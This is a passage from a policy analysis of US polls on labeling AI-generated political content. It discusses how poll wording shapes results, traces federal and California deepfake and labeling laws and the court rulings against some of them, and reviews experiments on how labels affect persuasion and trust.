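Mandatory labels do conflict with the view that the state shouldn't force anyone to speak. FIRE campaigns against disclosure requirements for AI content that it considers vague or too broad, and a label that covers half the screen could spoil a parody. But FIRE's poll question, in which respondents chose between free speech and stopping deception, doesn't measure how many voters share those objections. The Maryland surveys come closer, because respondents read a free-speech argument against labels, and about 80% still favored the law.

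### Do people agree with whatever they read?

FIRE's poll also illustrates *acquiescence bias*, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that 77% thought free speech should be the government's main priority in AI laws. In the same poll, 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech. The two figures add up to 151%, so at least 51% of voters must have endorsed both statements, even though they set opposite priorities.

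Part of the contradiction comes from how FIRE counted the answers. Its accounts of the poll give 39%, 63% and 77% for what appears to be the same statement about free speech, probably because they include different levels of agreement. The account that gives 39% for that statement gives 41% for the one about misinformation. These figures add up to less than 100%, so it's possible that nobody strongly endorsed both. People who say that two opposing statements each describe them "somewhat" may see merit in both.

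The Boston University poll could have the same problem, since respondents rated how much they agreed that AI content should be labeled. Some of the 84% who agreed might also have agreed that people should be free to post AI images without a label. However, half of the respondents strongly agreed, and polls where respondents chose between favoring and opposing a rule also found large majorities in favor. Acquiescence may have inflated the figure, but a majority would probably have supported labeling without it.

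FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 poll, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI, and 72% were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation of expression made with AI. Supporters of regulation could accurately cite the first figure, and opponents the second.

### How sponsors choose their questions

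The answer to a trade-off question depends on what the pollster puts on each side. FIRE asked about free speech, while the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about dangerous users. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 65% thought keeping AI away from bad actors was more important than providing its benefits to everyone. Few people want to lose protected speech or let bad actors have powerful technology, and in both polls the sponsor's preferred side got the most support.

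A more extreme alternative produces a more extreme result. In July 2025, RMG Research asked voters whether it was better to allow speech that is sometimes offensive and inaccurate or to have the government determine what speech is allowed. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) reports that 85% chose free speech and 10% chose the government. When asked which worried them more, 64% chose the government deciding what news to allow and 32% chose disinformation and fake news. Neither question was about AI or labels, but together with FIRE's they show how much support for free speech depends on the alternative offered.

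Sponsors can also influence the answers without asking a trade-off question. Fairclough and Blank report that Data for Progress and Accountable Tech brought up deepfakes before labels. FIRE asked voters about officials abusing AI rules to suppress criticism, and 81% were concerned. Either poll might have had different results if it had started with the other's questions.

The same polling company can also work for sponsors with different aims. In October 2024, Morning Consult polled 2,001 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates AI safeguards. MacKenzie's *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They've Been Exposed to AI Misinformation* emphasized that 55% said they had seen AI-generated misinformation during the election campaign. Respondents can't have known whether all of it was made with AI. Both sponsors may have received accurate data and still left readers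 with very different ideas of what voters want.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Randomly giving respondents different versions of a question would show how much the wording matters. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on support for AI labels. Researchers have instead randomized the labels to see how people react to the content. For example, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on 3,861 British adults in which only some participants saw an AI label at the end of a news article. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) is also about how labels affect an audience, not how to word questions about support for them.

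Brennen's team compared two labels that states require on political ads. Michigan's says someone "manipulated" the video by technical means, and Florida's says generative AI helped create it. People who saw the Michigan label mostly guessed the ad came from ordinary video editing. The wording of a poll question can probably similarly change what people think the question refers to.

In a simple experiment, a pollster could ask half the sample about "AI-generated" political ads and the other half the same question about "deceptive AI-generated" ads, and separately randomize whether a neutral option appears. YouGov's September sample of 3,338 adults would have been large enough to detect an effect of about 3 points from either change, or about 4 points after allowing for weighting.

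## How do the polls relate to deepfake and labeling laws?

Several poll questions closely match actual bills, so public opinion can be compared with what lawmakers and judges did. The table pairs five federal bills and three California laws (marked AB, for Assembly Bill) with the poll question closest to each. Congress passed none of the five bills, and a federal judge struck down two of the three California laws.

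| Measure | Main requirement | Nearest poll question (% for) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3875 (AI Transparency in Elections Act) | Disclaimer on political ads made substantially with AI | Tech Policy Press and YouGov, 2024 (87) | Expired January 2025 |
| S. 2770 (Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act) | Ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates | Tech Policy Press and YouGov, 2024 (78) | Expired January 2025 |
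| AI Labeling Act | Visible label and machine-readable mark on AI content | Boston University, 2025 (84) | 2023 bill expired; new bill sent to committee in June 2026 |
| H.R. 3831 (AI Disclosure Act) | Disclaimer on all generative AI output | Verasight, 2025 (71) | Expired January 2025 |
| DEEP FAKES Accountability Act | People who make deepfakes must mark them as fake | University of Maryland, 2024 (83) and 2025 (80) | Expired January 2025 |
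| AB 2355 | Disclaimer on political committees' AI ads | YouGov, September 2024 (62) | Took effect January 2025 |
| AB 2839 | Ban on deceptive election content | YouGov, September 2024 (57) | Struck down August 2025 |
| AB 2655 | Large platforms must remove or label deceptive election content | YouGov, September 2024 (65) | Struck down August 2025 |

Some poll questions match the laws better than others. YouGov asked only about "deceptive" content, while AB 2355 covers any committee ad with substantial AI content. Boston University's question and the AI Labeling Act both combine visible labels with watermarks.

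### What happened in Congress?

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced S. 3875 in March 2024. Its disclaimer rule exempted minor edits such as cropping, according to the Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski's *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (2024). S. 2770 would have banned deceptive AI content about candidates, except in parody, satire and news reports. Klobuchar presented the two bills as complementary. Elon Musk, for example, had just shared a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. S. 2770 would have allowed the video, but S. 3875 would have required it to carry a disclaimer.

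On July 31, 2024, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass both bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Republican Senator Deb Fischer objected both times. According to the Congressional Record (2024), Fischer called the ban vague and overly broad, and compared the disclaimer bill to earlier failed bills that put "new Federal burdens" on free speech. The Senate never held a recorded vote, so it is unclear how many senators supported either bill.

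The two House bills from 2023 never reached a vote. The AI Disclosure Act would have covered everything that generative AI produces, including harmless content. The DEEP FAKES Accountability Act would have put the duty to label on people who make deepfakes, and the proposal in the Maryland surveys closely resembles this second bill.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*. AI companies would have to build a clear label into AI-generated content, along with machine-readable data on which system made it and when. Platforms would have to show users a label on any content that carries this data, and could not remove the data. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these rules, and courts could award up to $25,000 per violation against people who knowingly fake or remove disclosures. Senators from both parties introduced the bill on June 24, and the Senate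 referred it to the commerce committee.

As of late 2026, the United States has no general federal labeling requirement. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists new versions of S. 2770 and S. 3875 that had been introduced but had not advanced by August 3. The only enacted law on the list, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule on AI in campaign ads.

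### California's three laws

Californians strongly supported labels before their state passed its 2024 laws. DiCamillo (2023), in *Broad-based, bipartisan support for state government action to counter threats*, reports on a University of California, Berkeley poll of 6,342 registered voters in October 2023. Of these, 87% agreed that tech firms and social platforms should have to clearly label deepfakes and other AI-made images, video and audio, and 7% disagreed. Support was 91% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans, a wider gap than in the national polls.

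This agree-or-disagree format can inflate support, but respondents weren't simply agreeing with everything, since 60% disagreed that companies can be counted on to address these dangers without government involvement. The parties were more divided on the government's role. 86% of Democrats said the state had a responsibility to protect people from political disinformation, deepfakes and AI in the 2024 elections, compared with 54% of Republicans. Some Republicans apparently like the requirement more than they like state involvement.

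Governor Gavin Newsom signed the three laws on September 17, 2024. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024) summarizes them, and Levi, Rosen and colleagues, in *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content*, give the details:

- **AB 2355** requires political committees to put a notice on ads that AI generated or substantially altered. The notice must read "This ad was generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence."
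- **AB 2839** prohibited people from knowingly distributing deceptive election content, such as a fake video likely to harm a candidate's chances. Satire was legal only with a disclaimer.
- **AB 2655** required platforms with at least a million California users to remove certain deceptive content that users reported in the 120 days before an election. Outside that period, they had to label it.

A satirist, a satirical website and other plaintiffs sued over California's AB 2839, and Judge John Mendez ruled for them in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He agreed that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and allowed those that helped one. It also treated candidates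 and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. Such a law has to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available, a test called *strict scrutiny*. Mendez found that California had not shown why defamation suits, fact-checking or public education wouldn't work.

The disclaimer on satire was a separate problem because it forced people to say something they didn't want to say. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that the judge found the law both censored and compelled speech.

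The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked that law on a different ground, Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A state law can't override it, however popular the state law is. Neither ruling concerned AB 2355, the law closest to a plain disclosure requirement.

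### Laws in other states and in Europe

More than half of states have passed laws on AI-generated deepfakes in elections, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, but some have failed in court. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in January a federal judge struck down a Hawaii law that banned deceptive election media unless they carried a prominent disclaimer. The judge said the state hadn't shown that voter education would work less well than the law.

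A Montana case came closer to the question pollsters ask. The state required a disclaimer on AI-generated ads that run within 60 days of an election and aim to hurt a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters. In September 2026 a federal judge found that the requirement probably violates the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against the plaintiffs, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Courts may therefore reject a law even if it only requires a label and doesn't ban the ad.

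California's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, covers more than elections. It requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate, to let users add a visible label, and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date from January to August 2, 2026. The European Union's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks, and it requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. As adopted in 2024, the act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for both duties, but the European Commission later proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

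### Did polls influence legislators?

There is little direct evidence that polls influenced these laws. In their exchange over the two Senate bills, neither Klobuchar nor Fischer mentioned a poll. Klobuchar cited laws in 18 states, support from more than 40 national security experts and officials, and a fake robocall of President Biden telling people not to vote. The announcement of California's laws doesn't mention polls either. *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from Senator John Curtis' office, names 15 organizations that endorse the AI Labeling Act of 2026 but cites no survey.

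The polls also could not have influenced decisions made before they took place. Texas and California passed their first election deepfake laws in 2019, four years before the earliest poll covered here. The Tech Policy Press poll took place almost a month after Fischer blocked the Senate bills. The California laws probably prompted YouGov's September poll, which ran two days after Newsom signed them and covered the same three subjects, including a three-day deadline for platforms like the one in AB 2655.

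The Berkeley poll is the most likely to have influenced legislation, since it came out ten months before the California laws and asked about state action. The press release quotes the head of California Common Cause, an advocacy group that had launched an organization to work on AI and elections a week earlier. The group could have taken the results to lawmakers, but that doesn't show that the results changed anyone's vote.

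Politicians also have their own reasons to act, because election deepfakes impersonate them. According to Klobuchar, the Texas law passed unanimously and Minnesota's drew about one vote against. These margins are consistent with the polls, but also with legislators mainly protecting themselves. Still, lawmakers may read polls without citing them, so the lack of polls in these documents doesn't prove that polls had no effect.

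Court rulings are easier to trace in legislative records than polls are. In January 2026, the Vermont legislature's materials on S. 23, a bill about synthetic media in elections, included Mendez (2025), the decision on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

### How can such a popular measure fail?

One possible reason is that few people choose candidates based on the issue. A senator who blocks a labeling bill takes little risk if the bill's supporters care much more about prices or immigration. This is plausible, but the polls covered here don't test it. The Berkeley poll found that 60% of voters were "very concerned" about disinformation, deepfakes and AI in the coming elections, but it didn't ask them to rank that concern against other issues.

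Free-speech law is a better-documented obstacle. Many respondents in the 2025 Maryland survey accepted the same point about defamation law that Mendez made but still favored labels. Voters can weigh that argument against a law's benefits, but a judge applying strict scrutiny must strike the law down if a less restrictive alternative would work.

Lawmakers may therefore have a better chance with a rule that covers all AI ads than with one limited to harmful or deceptive ones. Such a rule doesn't favor positive ads over negative ones, and Klobuchar argued that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. A broad rule also fits the preferences Brennen's team found, which extended to innocuous uses of AI and were shared by both parties, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. But it would burden more speech and could still fail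 in court.

Bans and removal rules have less public support than labels. Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025) reports that 51% of US adults want the government to restrict false information online even if this limits freedom of information. Sponsors of a law that combines labels with removal can't assume that the majorities who support labels also support the whole law.

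Even a valid law may be hard to enforce. A foreign group that makes a fake robocall is unlikely to add a disclaimer, and officials may never find out who made the call. Another obstacle is a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its effect on election disclaimers would depend on the final text.

### Do labels change what people believe?

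Some supporters of labeling may expect a label to make AI-generated messages less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, from 0 to 100. They then read an AI-written argument for the policy and rated their support again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the argument, another that a human policy expert wrote it, and the third was told nothing about the author.

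The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference, with an estimated effect of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so inattention can't explain this result. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

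This is good evidence about accurate written arguments on topics where few people have firm views, but much weaker evidence about deepfakes. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers who were persuaded weren't being fooled, and learning that AI wrote a sound argument is no reason to reject it. A label on a fake video of a candidate is more important because viewers learn from it that the event may never have happened. The phrase "expert AI model" may also have made the source sound more credible than an ordinary label would.

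AI labels on political ads can hurt the candidate who runs the ad. Brennen's team showed participants two ads for fictional candidates in local races, with Michigan's disclaimer, Florida's or none. Up to 37% didn't recall any notice about AI. When an attack ad carried a disclaimer, participants tended to think worse of the candidate who ran it than of the candidate it attacked, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. A voter might welcome that effect if the ad is deceptive, but a broad rule would require the same disclaimer from a campaign that used AI only to draw a background.

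The penalty may not depend on whether an ad uses AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that disclaimers made viewers more skeptical of an ad's message even when the ad contained no AI content. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation conducted the study, and political consultants have an interest in avoiding disclaimers. Still, the result is consistent with Brennen's and with Pew's finding on AI-written speeches.

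### Does unlabeled content seem more real?

One objection in the Maryland surveys was that people will trust any fake without a label. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) provides some relevant evidence from an experiment on 2,870 British adults. Everyone read the same news article, with either a real photo or a nearly identical AI-generated one. Some saw a photographer's credit on the real photo or a label on the AI image, while others saw neither.

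Without a credit, 47.2% of participants thought the real photo was AI-generated, and 45.8% thought the same of the unlabeled AI image. Adding a credit to the real photo lowered its figure only to 42.9%. At least in this setting, people didn't treat a missing label as proof that a picture was real. However, each participant saw just one picture, so the experiment didn't test how people respond once they're used to seeing labels on most AI content. Testing that would require showing people labeled and unlabeled images together, ideally over weeks.

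In the experiment, people who thought the picture was AI-generated also rated the news outlet lower and were about 10 percentage points less likely to want its newsletter, even when the photo was real. Labels on AI images do little to help photographers when people don't believe their real pictures. The AI Labeling Act of 2026 partly addresses this problem by requiring platforms to make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake.

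These results don't undermine support for labels among people who just want to know how something was made. A voter can want to know that AI wrote an argument and still find it convincing. Brennen's participants preferred disclaimers on innocuous AI ads, which suggests that many people see labels this way, since those ads contain no deception to correct.
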